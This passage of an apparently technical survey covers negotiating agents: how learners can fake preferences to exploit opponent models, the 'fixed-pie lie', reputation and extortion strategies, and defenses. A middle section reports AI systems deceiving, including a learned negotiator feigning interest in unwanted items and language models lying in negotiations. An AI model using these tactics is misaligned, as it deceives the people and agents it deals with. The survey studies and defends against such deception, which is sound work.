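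The learner has more trouble collecting its gain. To reach (5,3), it has to offer X and ask for Y and Z, which is unlikely behavior for a party that values X most. If it makes this offer on its next turn, the probability of the false weights drops to 0.68 and the agent's target rises to 3.32. An agent that updates its model before replying will reject the offer.

If the learner repeats its demand for X and Y once before it offers X, the agent still assigns probability 0.99 to the false weights after the offer. The agent's target is then about 3.01, so the learner only has to add a very small share of Y.

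Other kinds of preference model also learn from the bids an opponent chooses. The competition agent *ChargingBoul* (2025), for example, updates a frequency-based model with each bid it receives. An opponent that keeps asking for something it doesn't want can distort those frequencies too.

### The misrepresentation game

In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016) studied the same kind of lie in negotiations with people. In the game they define, a negotiator learns the other side's preferences while revealing little, then claims false preferences that maximize the negotiator's own payoff from a deal the other side will think fair and efficient.

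Their example is a basket of three apples and three oranges. A man values every piece of fruit at \$5, while a woman values apples at \$10 and doesn't want oranges. In the fair deal, she takes two apples and he takes the rest, which gives each of them \$20. If she claims to like all fruit equally, three pieces each seems fair. She then takes the apples, worth \$30 to her, and he gets the oranges, worth \$15 to him.

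To find the best lie, the researchers treat each party's preferences as a ranking of the issues. For every false ranking the liar could claim, they find the deal that would look efficient and fair, then choose the ranking whose deal is worth most to the liar under its true preferences. When all issues have the same number of levels, the best lie is to claim the opponent's own ranking. The researchers call this the "fixed-pie lie", after people's tendency to assume the other side wants exactly what they do.

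Across all 14,400 combinations of two parties' rankings of five issues, the lie never hurt the liar. With divisible issues, it helped in every case except where the parties' preferences really were identical. The opponent then always got exactly half of its maximum, which is also the lower limit in the three-issue example.

#### Lying before knowing what the opponent wants

The liar usually has to learn the opponent's ranking first. In the algorithm that Gratch and colleagues propose, the liar asks questions such as whether the opponent prefers apples to oranges. It chooses each question to reduce its worst-case loss from guessing the ranking wrong. People expect information in return, so after each answer the liar claims to have the same preference.

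In simulations with five issues and opposite rankings, the number of questions ranged from 1 to 10. The fixed-pie lie earned the most once the liar had learned the full ranking. Lying also beat honesty when the liar asked only a few questions, but honesty did better at some points in between. An early lie can trap the liar. If the liar claims to love apples and then learns that the opponent dislikes them, it must either take the apples or admit that it lied.

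#### How people judged the liar

The researchers then asked 75 people online to imagine dividing a basket of fruit, and showed them a dialogue with an opponent. Everyone received the same offer, and only the opponent's statements about its preferences differed. People rated the offer and the opponent from 1 to 5.

| Opponent | Accepted the offer | Fairness | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
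| Told the fixed-pie lie | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Stated its preferences honestly | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 | 3.04 |
| Gave no information | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.19 |

People thought the liar's offer was fairer than the other two opponents' offers. The differences in fairness and acceptance were statistically significant, while the differences in trust were not. However, the honest opponent was telling the truth about a lopsided offer. The experiment therefore shows that a lie can make an unequal deal look fair, but it doesn't compare lying with making an even offer.

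The participants also only read a dialogue. In *Fixed-pie Lie in Action* (2017), Nazari, Lucas and Gratch had people negotiate with a lying agent, which won more points than they did but still seemed fair and honest to them. When the agent pushed for more, it gained a lot in the short term but left people dissatisfied.

### Learners and language models that mislead

A learner can discover this kind of deception without being instructed to. In 2017, researchers at Meta trained a program to negotiate with people. *AI Deception* (2023) recounts that the program learned to feign interest in items it didn't want so that it could later "concede" them. This tactic lets a learner win concessions in return for items it doesn't value, even from an agent that tries to estimate how much its opponent gives up.

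Language models can also lie in words. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate in scenarios from business school courses, and used another model to judge how often they lied. The rates ranged from about 11% for Grok 4 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5.2 at 34%. When the gap between two opponents' lie rates was one standard deviation wider, the model that lied more took about 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus.

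That advantage is small, and it is a correlation across all kinds of lies, including invented costs and rival offers. Models often lied more when price was the only issue. The lying rate for o4-mini-high was 6% with several issues and 47% with price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that claims about costs or urgency are hard to check in a negotiation over price.

Training can make a model less deceptive. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure deception by how much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth after a conversation than before it. They used this measure as a penalty when training a model to persuade buyers to view a house. The trained model scored 0.11, 78% lower than the 0.49 of a standard instruction-tuned version. Its average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 against 0.53,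 though both varied a lot between conversations.

The same measure would work for a preference model. In the three-issue example, an agent that starts with equal weights is off by a total of 2, and by 4 after the fixed-pie lie. A tester who knows the true weights can therefore detect the deception even in negotiations where the learner fails to profit from it.

A ban on false statements wouldn't stop a learner that misleads only through its offers. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) counts untrue claims by negotiating agents as misaligned behavior, but excludes tactics that can be legitimate, such as "preference hardening". Gratch and his co-authors note that the American Bar Association's code, which forbids lawyers from misrepresenting facts, doesn't treat statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts.

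### What misleading can cost the learner

The agent might accept the learner's misleading offer of Z, which would produce a deal of (3,1), worse for both than (4,4). The learner gains 1 if the deception works and loses 1 if the agent accepts too soon, so the attempt is worthwhile on average as long as the chance of early acceptance is below one half. That chance is low at the start but rises near a deadline if the agent becomes willing to accept almost anything.

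The losses are larger when both sides try to mislead each other about their preferences. Suppose each side has a model of the other and can bid either truthfully or as if it had the other's weights.

| | Agent bids truthfully | Agent copies the learner's weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner bids truthfully** | (4, 4) | (3, 5) |
| **Learner copies the agent's weights** | (5, 3) | (2, 2) |

If both deceive, each gets the issue it values least and half of Y. The payoffs have the structure of a game of chicken. Each side's best reply is to deceive a truthful opponent and bid truthfully against a deceiver, so whoever can commit to deceiving first has the advantage.

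Mutual misreporting doesn't have to end badly if the parties can tell subtler lies. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) analyzed a game in which both parties choose what utility functions to report. For a class of bargaining solutions that includes Nash's, the equilibrium outcomes include the deals that a competitive market would produce if both parties had equal budgets and bought according to their true preferences.

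In the three-issue example, that deal is (4,4). Both parties can sustain it by bidding as if their weights were (3,2,3). The agent then seems to need 4, half of its apparent total of 8. The learner can supply that with the least loss by giving up X and half of Y, which takes away 2 of its 6, so it can't get more than 4 by lying. But the agent can't work out which weights to fake unless it already knows the learner's real preferences.

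#### Detection over repeated dealings

A learner that deals with the same agent many times also risks losing future deals. Suppose each later deal is worth a fraction $d$ of the one before, the agent detects the deception with probability $q$ after each deal, and it then refuses to deal again. Deceiving every time is worth $5/(1-d(1-q))$, while honesty is worth $4/(1-d)$. Deception therefore pays only if

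$$q < \frac{1-d}{4d}$$

With $d = 0.9$, a detection rate of about 3% per deal is enough to make honesty better. But the agent also loses its own future deals by walking away, so the learner may doubt that the agent would do it.

Repeated play may not correct a victim's misplaced trust. *When Agents Lie* had language models make public announcements and then act in six games over 10 rounds, though none was a bargaining game. When different models played together, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all 10.

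### Preference models that resist deception

Gratch and colleagues suggest testing a suspected liar with a reversed offer. When the woman asks for all the apples, the man can propose taking them himself and giving her the oranges. If she really likes all fruit equally, she shouldn't mind.

In the three-issue example, the agent can run this test without giving up any value. When the learner asks for Y and Z, the agent can offer it X instead and keep Y and Z, which together are worth 3 to the agent, the same as X. Under the faked weights, the learner should be indifferent between the two deals. But X is actually worth only 1 to the learner, so it will refuse. Hindriks and Tykhonov's method learns only from bids, so a builder would have to add a rule for learning from refusals.

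A learner that lies carefully can prepare for the test by faking values of (2.9, 2, 1.1) for X, Y and Z. Y and Z together then appear to be worth 3.1 to the learner and X only 2.9, which gives it an excuse to refuse the agent's offer of X. The agent can respond by adding a fifth of Y to the offer, which raises its apparent value to 3.3, but the agent loses 0.4 if the learner accepts.

#### Discounting cheap signals

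The agent could also model the deception itself. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated a buyer who walks to either an apple or an orange while a seller watches. The seller then sets prices for a second purchase. If a naive buyer walks eight steps for an apple, a Bayesian seller infers that apples are worth at least 8 to the buyer and charges just under that.

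A buyer who expects the seller to infer its preferences from its choices will take a nearby apple even when it prefers oranges, so that the seller lowers the price of oranges. A seller who expects this trick ignores the choice of a nearby item, because a deceptive buyer would choose that item whatever it preferred. The seller still learns from a buyer who walks a long way to an item, since faking that preference would take more effort. When the researchers added a still more sophisticated buyer, it could do little to deceive this seller.

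This suggests that a bargaining agent should give less weight to bids it was almost certain to reject. If the agent is sure to refuse the learner's early demand for X and Y, the learner risks nothing by making it, so the demand is weak evidence of the learner's preferences. A later bid that the agent might well accept is stronger evidence, because the learner would be bound by the deal.

In the extreme case, the agent ignores the bids and treats all six rankings of the issues as equally likely. It expects equal weights on average and holds out for 3.5. That limits the learner to 4.5, but the agent also gives up the chance of 4 against an honest learner. If the learner's weights really are (3,2,1), the fair deal is (3,3), and the agent's demand for 3.5 could end the talks. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* found that overly cautious agents in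 simulations similarly lost out by wrongly concluding that honest partners were tricking them.

#### Looking for contradictions

Another defense is to look for behavior that doesn't fit the model. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes anomaly detection to limit deception. In the three-issue example, the agent would naturally look for an anomaly when the learner offers X, because a party with the weights (3,2,1) would rarely do that so early. The agent could then test the learner with a reversed offer before accepting.

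In *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, Nazari and Gratch studied a large set of recorded face-to-face negotiations and found that dishonest negotiators win while seeming fair, but also give off signals an algorithm could detect.

An agent can also compare an opponent's bids with what the opponent says. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) combines offers and statements in one Bayesian estimate, which led to better results than using offers alone. The method is designed to learn preferences, not to detect lies, and a dishonest opponent can make its statements match its bids. An agent that tracks statements and bids separately could at least notice when they conflict.

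### Compared with ignoring preferences

A learner can't mislead a plain matcher about its preferences, because the matcher doesn't take them into account. But the learner can already get (5,3) with the cheap-issue attack, the same deal it gets by completely deceiving an agent that aims at the Nash point.

| Agent | Learner bids sincerely | Learner plays its best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in its own utility, no model | (5, 3) | (5, 3) |
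| Aims at the estimated Nash point | (4, 4) | (5, 3) |

In this example, the preference model can help the agent and can't leave it with a worse deal than plain matching would, but it can make the agent lose a deal altogether. If an honest learner's bids happen to suggest the weights (0.5,2,3.5), the agent will hold out for 4.25, and the learner may refuse. An agent that catches a liar gains nothing by switching to plain matching, since that gives the liar (5,3) anyway, and does better to keep a target based on its prior beliefs.

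The lower limit of 3 protects only an agent that uses the model to set its target. An agent that instead estimates how much the learner has sacrificed, and gives up that much of its own utility in return, can get less than 3. If it believes that X is worth 4 of the learner's total of 6, and the learner offers it a share $f$ of X, the offer is worth $3f$ to the agent, which lowers its demand to $6 - 4f$. The offer meets the demand when $f = 6/7$, which leaves the agent with about 2.6, and it would get even less if it believed that the learner valued X more.

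## Inferring who the counterpart is, and limiting the loss

When two parties bargain only over a price, each already knows which way the other wants it to go, so an agent has no priorities to infer. But it doesn't know the opponent's limit, or reservation value, and it may not know what type of opponent it faces, such as one that matches concessions or one that will never move. It can use Bayes' rule to infer limits and types, just as it can for preferences.

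### Estimating the other side's limit

Zeng and Sycara (1998), in *Bayesian learning in negotiation*, give the example of a buyer who thinks that a supplier's reservation price is either \$100 or \$90, with equal probability. The buyer also knows that suppliers in this trade usually ask for 17% more than their reservation price. It therefore expects an asking price of \$117 with probability 0.30 if the reservation price is \$100, but only 0.05 if it is \$90. When the supplier asks for \$117, the probability of the higher reservation price becomes

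$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.857$$

The buyer's average estimate rises from \$95 to \$98.57, and it bids that amount.

A bid of \$98.57 is sensible while the talks continue, but it would be a poor final offer. A supplier with a limit of \$100 would refuse it, and one with a limit of \$90 would have taken less. If the goods are worth \$120 to the buyer, a final bid of \$100 gains \$20 for certain. A final bid of \$98.57 would gain slightly more if accepted, but the chance of that is only 14%, so the expected gain is about \$3.

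The supplier can also exploit the buyer's rule of thumb. A supplier with a limit of \$90 would normally ask for about \$105. If that price is as strong a sign of the lower limit as \$117 is of the higher one, the buyer would respond by bidding \$91.43. By asking for \$117 instead, the supplier raises the bid by about \$7. This is the same tactic as the extreme opening, except that it works by changing the buyer's beliefs instead of by exploiting a matching formula.

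Zeng and Sycara tested their method in simulated negotiations over prices from 0 to 100, running 500 in each setting. Agents that didn't learn changed their offers by 1.5% each turn and accepted any price within their limits. The researchers multiplied the two sides' shares of the surplus, which gives at most 0.25, when the split is even.

| Who learns | Average product of shares | Offers exchanged |
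|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.22 | 24 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 34 |
| Only the buyer | 0.15 | 28 |

The product was lowest when only the buyer learned, although the buyer did better than when both learned. Zeng and Sycara suspected that the buyer was taking advantage of the supplier. If every deal had divided the surplus the same way, a product of 0.15 would mean a split of about 82 to 18.

### Estimating the deadline too

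Yu, Ren and Zhang (2013), in *An adaptive bilateral negotiation model based on Bayesian learning*, do without the rule of thumb and estimate the opponent's deadline along with its limit. Their buyer starts with a range of possible deadlines and a range of possible limits for the seller, and divides the combinations into a grid of cells. After each of the seller's offers, the buyer does the following:

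1. It picks a random point in each cell as a guess at the seller's deadline and limit.
2. It fits a concession curve that starts at the seller's opening price, ends at the guessed point and follows the seller's offers as closely as possible.
3. It treats the correlation between the curve and the actual offers as the likelihood of that cell, and applies Bayes' rule.
4. It works out the best pace of concession for each guess, and combines these paces, giving more weight to the likelier cells.

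A correlation isn't really a likelihood. Two smooth falling curves can correlate strongly even if they end at different prices, so the method may be slow to tell cells apart. The method still helped the buyer in all three negotiations the researchers describe in detail. The last column below gives the midpoint between the two sides' limits.

| Seller's schedule | Price without learning | Price with learning | Even split |
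|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | 49.53 | 38.46 | 40.48 |
| Linear | 48.57 | 22.34 | 49.43 |
| Conceder | 33.38 | 20.58 | 30.86 |

Against the Boulware seller, learning raised the buyer's share of the surplus only from less than half to slightly more than half. The linear seller kept just 7% of the surplus.

All these sellers followed fixed schedules, and the method would misjudge the limit of a seller that matches concessions. Suppose the seller in the price example starts at 100 and matches absolute amounts, while the buyer starts at 30 and raises its bid by 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. The seller comes down to 90, 85 and 82.5, and seems to be approaching a limit of 80. Its real limit is 40, but its concessions are shrinking because the buyer's are. A buyer should therefore check whether the seller is matching before it tries to infer a limit.

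### A small chance of facing tit-for-tat

A belief about an opponent's type can change how a rational player behaves, even if the belief is probably wrong. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known final round, two rational players defect in every round if each is sure the other is rational. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so their choices in the round before can't affect what happens in it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

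Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a little doubt undermines this argument. They call the players Row and Column. Column thinks there is a small probability $q$ that Row can only play tit-for-tat, and that otherwise Row is rational. Mutual cooperation pays 1 each and mutual defection 0. A lone defector gets $t$, which is more than 1, and a lone cooperator gets $s$, which is negative. With $n$ rounds left, the argument runs as follows:

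1. If Row ever departs from tit-for-tat, Column knows that Row is rational. Both then defect until the end and get nothing more.
2. Column can cooperate until Row defects, and then defect for good. This earns $n$ if Row is the tit-for-tat player, and otherwise loses at most one payoff of $s$. Column can therefore expect at least $qn + s$, or $q(n-1) + 2s$ if it defected in the previous round.
3. By playing tit-for-tat, a rational Row finishes at most $t - s$ behind Column. Row can therefore expect at least $q(n-1) + 3s - t$.
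4. If Row defects after Column has cooperated, it gets at most $t$, followed by zeros. If it cooperates, it gets at least $s$ now and the guarantee from step 3 for the remaining $n-1$ rounds.

Comparing the two totals in step 4 shows that a rational Row keeps imitating tit-for-tat as long as

$$n > \frac{2t - 4s + 2q}{q}$$

Axelrod's payoffs, rescaled to fit, give $t = 2$ and $s = -0.5$. If $q$ is 0.1, Row imitates tit-for-tat whenever more than 62 rounds remain, whether the game lasts 200 rounds or a million. Kreps and his co-authors also prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. They note that their limits are loose, so cooperation may last longer than the formula guarantees.

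Cooperation can continue even when Column knows that Row is rational, if Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row then keeps up the pretense, and Column goes along with it because cooperating yields a higher payoff than exposing Row. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model directly with human players and found that it predicted the players' behavior well.

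In bargaining, this argument applies to a series of negotiations between the same parties. A single negotiation has only one payoff, so the parties have no future rewards to protect.

### Waiting out an opponent that may never yield

Within a single negotiation, the important question is whether the opponent will ever give way. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two parties whose demands add up to more than the whole surplus. Each party may be obstinate, meaning that it always makes the same demand and accepts nothing less. A flexible party can pretend to be obstinate.

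Suppose each party in the price example demands 0.6 of the surplus of 50. The seller insists on 70 and the buyer on 60, so they deadlock. Two absolute matchers also deadlock if each treats every offer beyond its own reservation value as no better than no deal.

Abreu and Gul prove that if both sides can make offers often enough, a party that shows any flexibility has in effect given in. Its opponent may still be obstinate, so the flexible party gains nothing from further delay. Each party therefore only has to decide how long to hold out, a contest that game theorists call a war of attrition.

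The rate at which a party gives in has to keep its opponent willing to wait. Let $a$ be the conceding party's own demand, $b$ the other party's demand, and $r$ the rate at which the other party discounts the future. The other party can give in now and receive $1-a$. If it waits for a short time $dt$, the delay costs it $r(1-a)\,dt$. But if the first party gives in at a rate $\lambda$, there is a chance $\lambda\,dt$ that the other party receives $b$ instead of $1-a$, a gain of $a+b-1$. The cost and the expected gain balance when

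$$\lambda = \frac{r(1-a)}{a+b-1}$$

If $\lambda$ were higher, the other party would not give in at that moment, and if it were lower, the other party would give in without waiting. With demands of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.1, $\lambda$ is $0.1 \times 0.4 / 0.2$, or 0.2. Each party then has about an 18% chance of giving in during each unit of time, as long as its opponent still thinks it might be flexible.

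An obstinate party never gives in, so the longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. If the initial probability that it is obstinate is $z$, its opponent becomes certain that it is after $T = -\ln(z)/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, that takes 11.5 units of time if $z$ is 0.1, and 23 if $z$ is 0.01.

In equilibrium, both sides must become certain at the same moment that the other will never give in. If the buyer became certain first, a flexible buyer would give in at once. A flexible seller would foresee this and stop giving in shortly beforehand, which contradicts the steady rate of giving in.

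If the seller is obstinate with probability 0.1 and the buyer with probability 0.01, the buyer must make up the difference at the start. It gives in immediately with probability

$$1 - 0.01 \times e^{0.2 \times 11.5} = 0.9$$

A flexible seller can therefore expect $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4$, or 0.58 of the surplus, while a flexible buyer can expect 0.4. The seller would also expect only 0.4 if it were no more likely than the buyer to be obstinate. Its reputation for obstinacy is worth 9 units of money in the price example, even though the seller is probably bluffing.

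The seller can lose this advantage by demanding more. Suppose it demands 0.8 but is still obstinate with probability 0.1. Its rate of giving in falls to 0.05 and the buyer's to 0.1, so each side now needs 46 units of time to convince the other that it is obstinate. The buyer no longer has to give in at the start, and the seller's expected share drops from 0.58 to 0.4.

Mutual stubbornness wastes surplus through delay even when it rarely prevents a deal. If both sides demand 0.6 and each is obstinate with probability 0.1, the talks fail only 1% of the time, but delay destroys more than a fifth of the surplus on average. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the theory in the laboratory by introducing obstinate types and found that participants imitated them.

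A less patient party, one that discounts the future more heavily, is also weaker. Its opponent has to give in faster to keep it waiting, so an opponent that still holds out proves its obstinacy sooner. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. Among the factors they varied, the discount factors stated in the prompts explained 90% of the variation in how the parties split the surplus. A company can therefore tell its agent to bargain as if the company were more patient than it is.

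### Why a few firm agents don't protect the rest

In both reputation models, even a small probability that a player is the firm type has a large effect, because flexible players imitate that type. A plain matching agent can't imitate it, since it follows its formula whatever the learner believes. Adding a few agents that punish exploitation to a group of matching agents therefore wouldn't protect the rest in this way.

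Suppose the learner in the three-issue example can get (5,3) from a plain matcher, but a fraction $f$ of agents are firm and end the talks if it tries. Every agent would accept the fair deal of (4,4). The attack is worth $5(1-f)$ to the learner on average, which is more than the fair deal's 4 unless at least a fifth of the agents are firm. If the firm agents instead refuse the unfair deal and settle for (4,4) a round later, when it is worth 3.6 to the learner, the attack is better than the fair deal until 71% of the agents are firm.

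The reputation models suggest a different design, in which the agent can play either role and chooses to act firm when the learner tests it. The learner then can't easily find out which agents will give way. The drawback is the delay that Abreu and Gul describe, especially if the learner is also pretending to be obstinate.

### Four limits and their cost in lost deals

A builder can also limit the loss without relying on what the learner believes. Each way of doing this prevents some worthwhile deals, and how many depends on who the agent meets. In the price-bargaining calculations below, the seller's price limit is still 40, and the buyers' limits are spread evenly between 40 and 90.

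#### A floor above the reservation value

The seller can set a price floor above its true limit and refuse to sell for less. The table compares exploiters, who always push the seller down to this floor, with buyers who split the surplus evenly but will pay the floor if they can afford it.

| Floor | Deals lost | Seller's average gain from fair buyers | Seller's average gain from exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
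| 40 | none | 12.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 20% | 12.5 | 8 |
| 65 | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 80 | 80% | 8 | 8 |

Raising the floor to 65 costs the seller nothing on average, even with fair buyers. The seller loses sales to buyers who can't afford 65, but earns more from those who can and would otherwise have paid less. The fair buyers bear the loss, and total surplus falls by a quarter. With a different spread of buyers, the seller could lose too.

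Some agents need a floor set at their reservation value, and it doesn't prevent any worthwhile deals. Liang and Xu found that the weakest group of language models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. They recommend an automatic profit check for the weaker models.

#### A fixed opening reference

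An absolute matcher measures concessions from the buyer's opening bid, so a buyer gains by opening low. The seller can instead measure from a typical opening bid, say 30, regardless of where this buyer opens. It then answers a bid of $b$ with $130-b$, capped at its opening price of 100. Compared with the ordinary rule, a buyer that opens at 10 pays 65 instead of 55, and a generous buyer that opens at 50 pays 65 instead of 75.

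But the buyer can no longer influence the final price, so the agent now sells at a fixed price of 65, reached in stages. It loses half its buyers, the same ones it would lose with a floor of 65. These might include a buyer with a limit of 60, who could have opened at 10 and bought at 55. A relative matcher with the same reference sells at 54.8 and loses about 30% of its buyers.

The seller could base the reference on the opening bids of earlier buyers. A learner that often negotiates with the seller could then lower the reference by opening low every time, so the seller should limit any one buyer's effect on it.

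#### Repaying each concession once

Averaged matching repays the same concession several times, and an agent that applies its price limits carelessly can repay a concession that the opponent has withdrawn and made again. An absolute matcher can prevent both by calculating its price from the opening offers and the latest bid instead of adding up successive changes.

The protocol can also help. In Zeng and Sycara's experiments, offers could move in only one direction and no party could repeat an offer, so nobody could make the same concession twice. These rules also break deadlocks, because each party has to concede something on every turn. But a party can't take back a mistaken offer.

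In Lee and Chang's two-issue simulations, pairs of relative matchers, which match each concession once, failed to agree far more often than pairs of averaged matchers, whose extra concessions closed gaps that would otherwise have ended the talks. Matching only once should cause far fewer additional failures against an opponent that concedes on a schedule.

#### Memory across negotiations

An agent that remembers past dealings can treat known exploiters differently. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents negotiated a series of projects, each needing four of the five votes. One agent was secretly trying to prevent agreement. After every game, the agents updated a trust score for each of the others, and only these scores carried over to the next game.

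One of the scoring methods was Bayesian. Each agent reported how often another party had behaved well or badly, and a formula turned the reports into an estimate of how reliable that party was. In its simplest form, the score is

$$\frac{\text{good reports} + 1}{\text{good reports} + \text{bad reports} + 2}$$

A stranger starts at 0.5, and a party with three good reports and one bad one scores 0.67. The version in the experiment also gave older reports less weight.

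The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but that alone didn't significantly increase the number of agreements. The agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the researchers told the agents how to use the scores. A builder therefore has to specify how the agent should respond to a low score, such as by raising its floor or asking for the first concession.

Refusing all further dealings is the harshest response, and a single false alarm then loses the agent an honest partner permanently. In the three-issue example, if each future deal is worth 0.9 times the one before, an honest partnership is worth 40 to the agent. With a 1% chance after each deal that the agent wrongly suspects the partner and never deals with it again, that value falls to about 36.7, a loss of 8%.

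A strategy that never forgives also punishes partners that are still learning. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) describes a game in which Alice can earn 2 per round if she always chooses the action her partner Bob expects. If she ever chooses the other action, Bob switches permanently to a safe action that gives her 1. Alice doesn't know which action Bob expects, so the best she can do is guess, for an average of 1.5. If she tries both actions to find out, she is certain to get only 1.

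Memory also helps only if the agent can recognize the opponent. A learner that trains against a private copy of the agent, or returns under a new name, leaves the agent no record to use.

### Steering the learner

Besides limiting what the learner can take, an agent could try to make cooperation the learner's most profitable choice. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that this is possible in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts that they proved a player can force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs using a strategy that depends only on the previous round.

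In an extortion strategy, the relationship is

$$\text{extortioner's payoff} - P = \chi \times (\text{opponent's payoff} - P)$$

where $P$ is the payoff from mutual defection and $\chi$ is the extortion factor. If $\chi$ is 3, the extortioner gains three times as much over mutual defection as its opponent does. Tit-for-tat is the special case with a factor of 1, as *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes.

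With Axelrod's payoffs, a player can enforce a factor of 3 by cooperating with the following probabilities, depending on the previous round.

| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

A learner that always defects gets 1 point per round. If it always cooperates, the extortioner defects in 4 of every 11 rounds on average, so the learner gets 1.91 points per round and the extortioner gets 3.73. The two payoffs rise together, so a learner that maximizes its own payoff also maximizes the extortioner's. It learns to cooperate fully, even though it gets much less than the 3 points that mutual cooperation would give.

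People can learn this too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) describes experiments in which people played against programs. When the games were long and the players knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs outperformed generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

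Extortion fails against an opponent that won't adapt. If two players both enforce an extortion factor of 3, the only payoffs that satisfy both equations are those of mutual defection. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) studies "unbending" strategies, which refuse to give in to extortion. Against them, a learning extortioner may find that it earns more by treating its opponent fairly.

This is hard to apply to bargaining. The relationship holds between long-run averages, so the parties would have to negotiate with each other many times. The agent would also have to know what each deal was worth to the learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players know all the payoffs, but in bargaining the learner can hide or fake its preferences.

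#### What a learner can discover

The agent's rule also has to be learnable. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that no learning algorithm can reliably cooperate with every adaptive partner, even if each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy. The proof uses a game in which Alice gets 1 if she and Bob choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If Alice committed to one action permanently, her long-run average would depend only on that action and not on her earlier choices. But Bob can keep increasing how long she must stick with an action before she sees its long-run average, so she never finds out which action is best. With ten actions, Bob can keep her average about 0.32 below what the best one would have earned her.

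This is a worst case, since it allows Bob to choose a strategy designed to defeat Alice's algorithm. But ordinary learners can also be slow to respond. Loftin and Oliehoek give the example of a partner who plays the best reply to everything Alice has done so far. If she chooses one action for 100 rounds and then changes to another, the partner won't follow until she has chosen the new action more than 100 times. A trust score that never discounts old evidence has the same problem.

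An agent that wants a learner to cooperate should respond quickly and consistently. Absolute matching with a lag of one does this, because the learner sees the result of each concession immediately. But a predictable response is easier to exploit, so the builder has to make sure the agent rewards only the behavior the builder wants.

### Reciprocators that learn

Most recent work on reciprocators that learn, or that face learners, concerns the prisoner's dilemma. In *Inferring to C or not to C*, Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2023) describe a "Bayesian tit-for-tat" player that estimates how likely its opponent is to cooperate after cooperation and after defection. It then adopts the most probable pair of values as its own strategy, whereas ordinary tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move.

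Patra and his co-authors also tested players that were somewhat less cooperative than they estimated their opponent to be, and others that were more generous. The less cooperative version outperformed a wider range of opponents. The generous version did better when cooperation brought a large benefit relative to its cost. But the opponents in these tests used fixed strategies, so the results don't measure how well Bayesian tit-for-tat resists a learner.

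Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, study games in which every player learns. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up $c$ and the other player gains $b$. A player's reciprocity is its probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates, minus its probability of cooperating after the other player defects. If a learner's partner has reciprocity $\rho$, the learner gives up $c$ with each additional act of cooperation and gets back $\rho b$ on average. The learner therefore becomes more cooperative if $\rho$ is greater than $c/b$, and less cooperative if it is smaller.

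In one simulation, 2,500 players repeatedly adjusted their strategies in whichever direction increased their own payoffs fastest. When all of them learned at the same rate, they ended up always defecting. When their learning rates varied enough, they ended up with generous tit-for-tat, which nearly always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. This happened because the slow learners kept reciprocating long enough for cooperation to start increasing the others' payoffs. The players became about as forgiving as they could be without making it profitable to defect against them.

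The closest equivalent in bargaining is *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022). In this game, two players simultaneously demand parts of a sum of money. Each gets what they demanded if the demands fit within the sum, and both get nothing if they don't. The players repeat the game for a known number of rounds without talking to each other, so each can influence the other only through its demands.

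Each learner counts how its opponent has responded in similar situations. For example, a learner may have demanded 6 out of 10 eight times in the same situation, and the opponent may have demanded 4 in the next round six of those times. The learner then estimates the probability of that response at about three quarters. Its initial beliefs adjust this estimate while it has little data. The learner then plans several rounds ahead, choosing the demands it expects to earn the highest total reward.

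That reward combines the learner's own profit with a measure of how fully the two players use the available money. Guy and colleagues found that their learners coordinated their demands, failed less often and earned more. This result depends on the reward valuing joint success. If the reward counted only the learner's own profit, a learner trained the same way could find out which demands make the opponent back down and keep making them.
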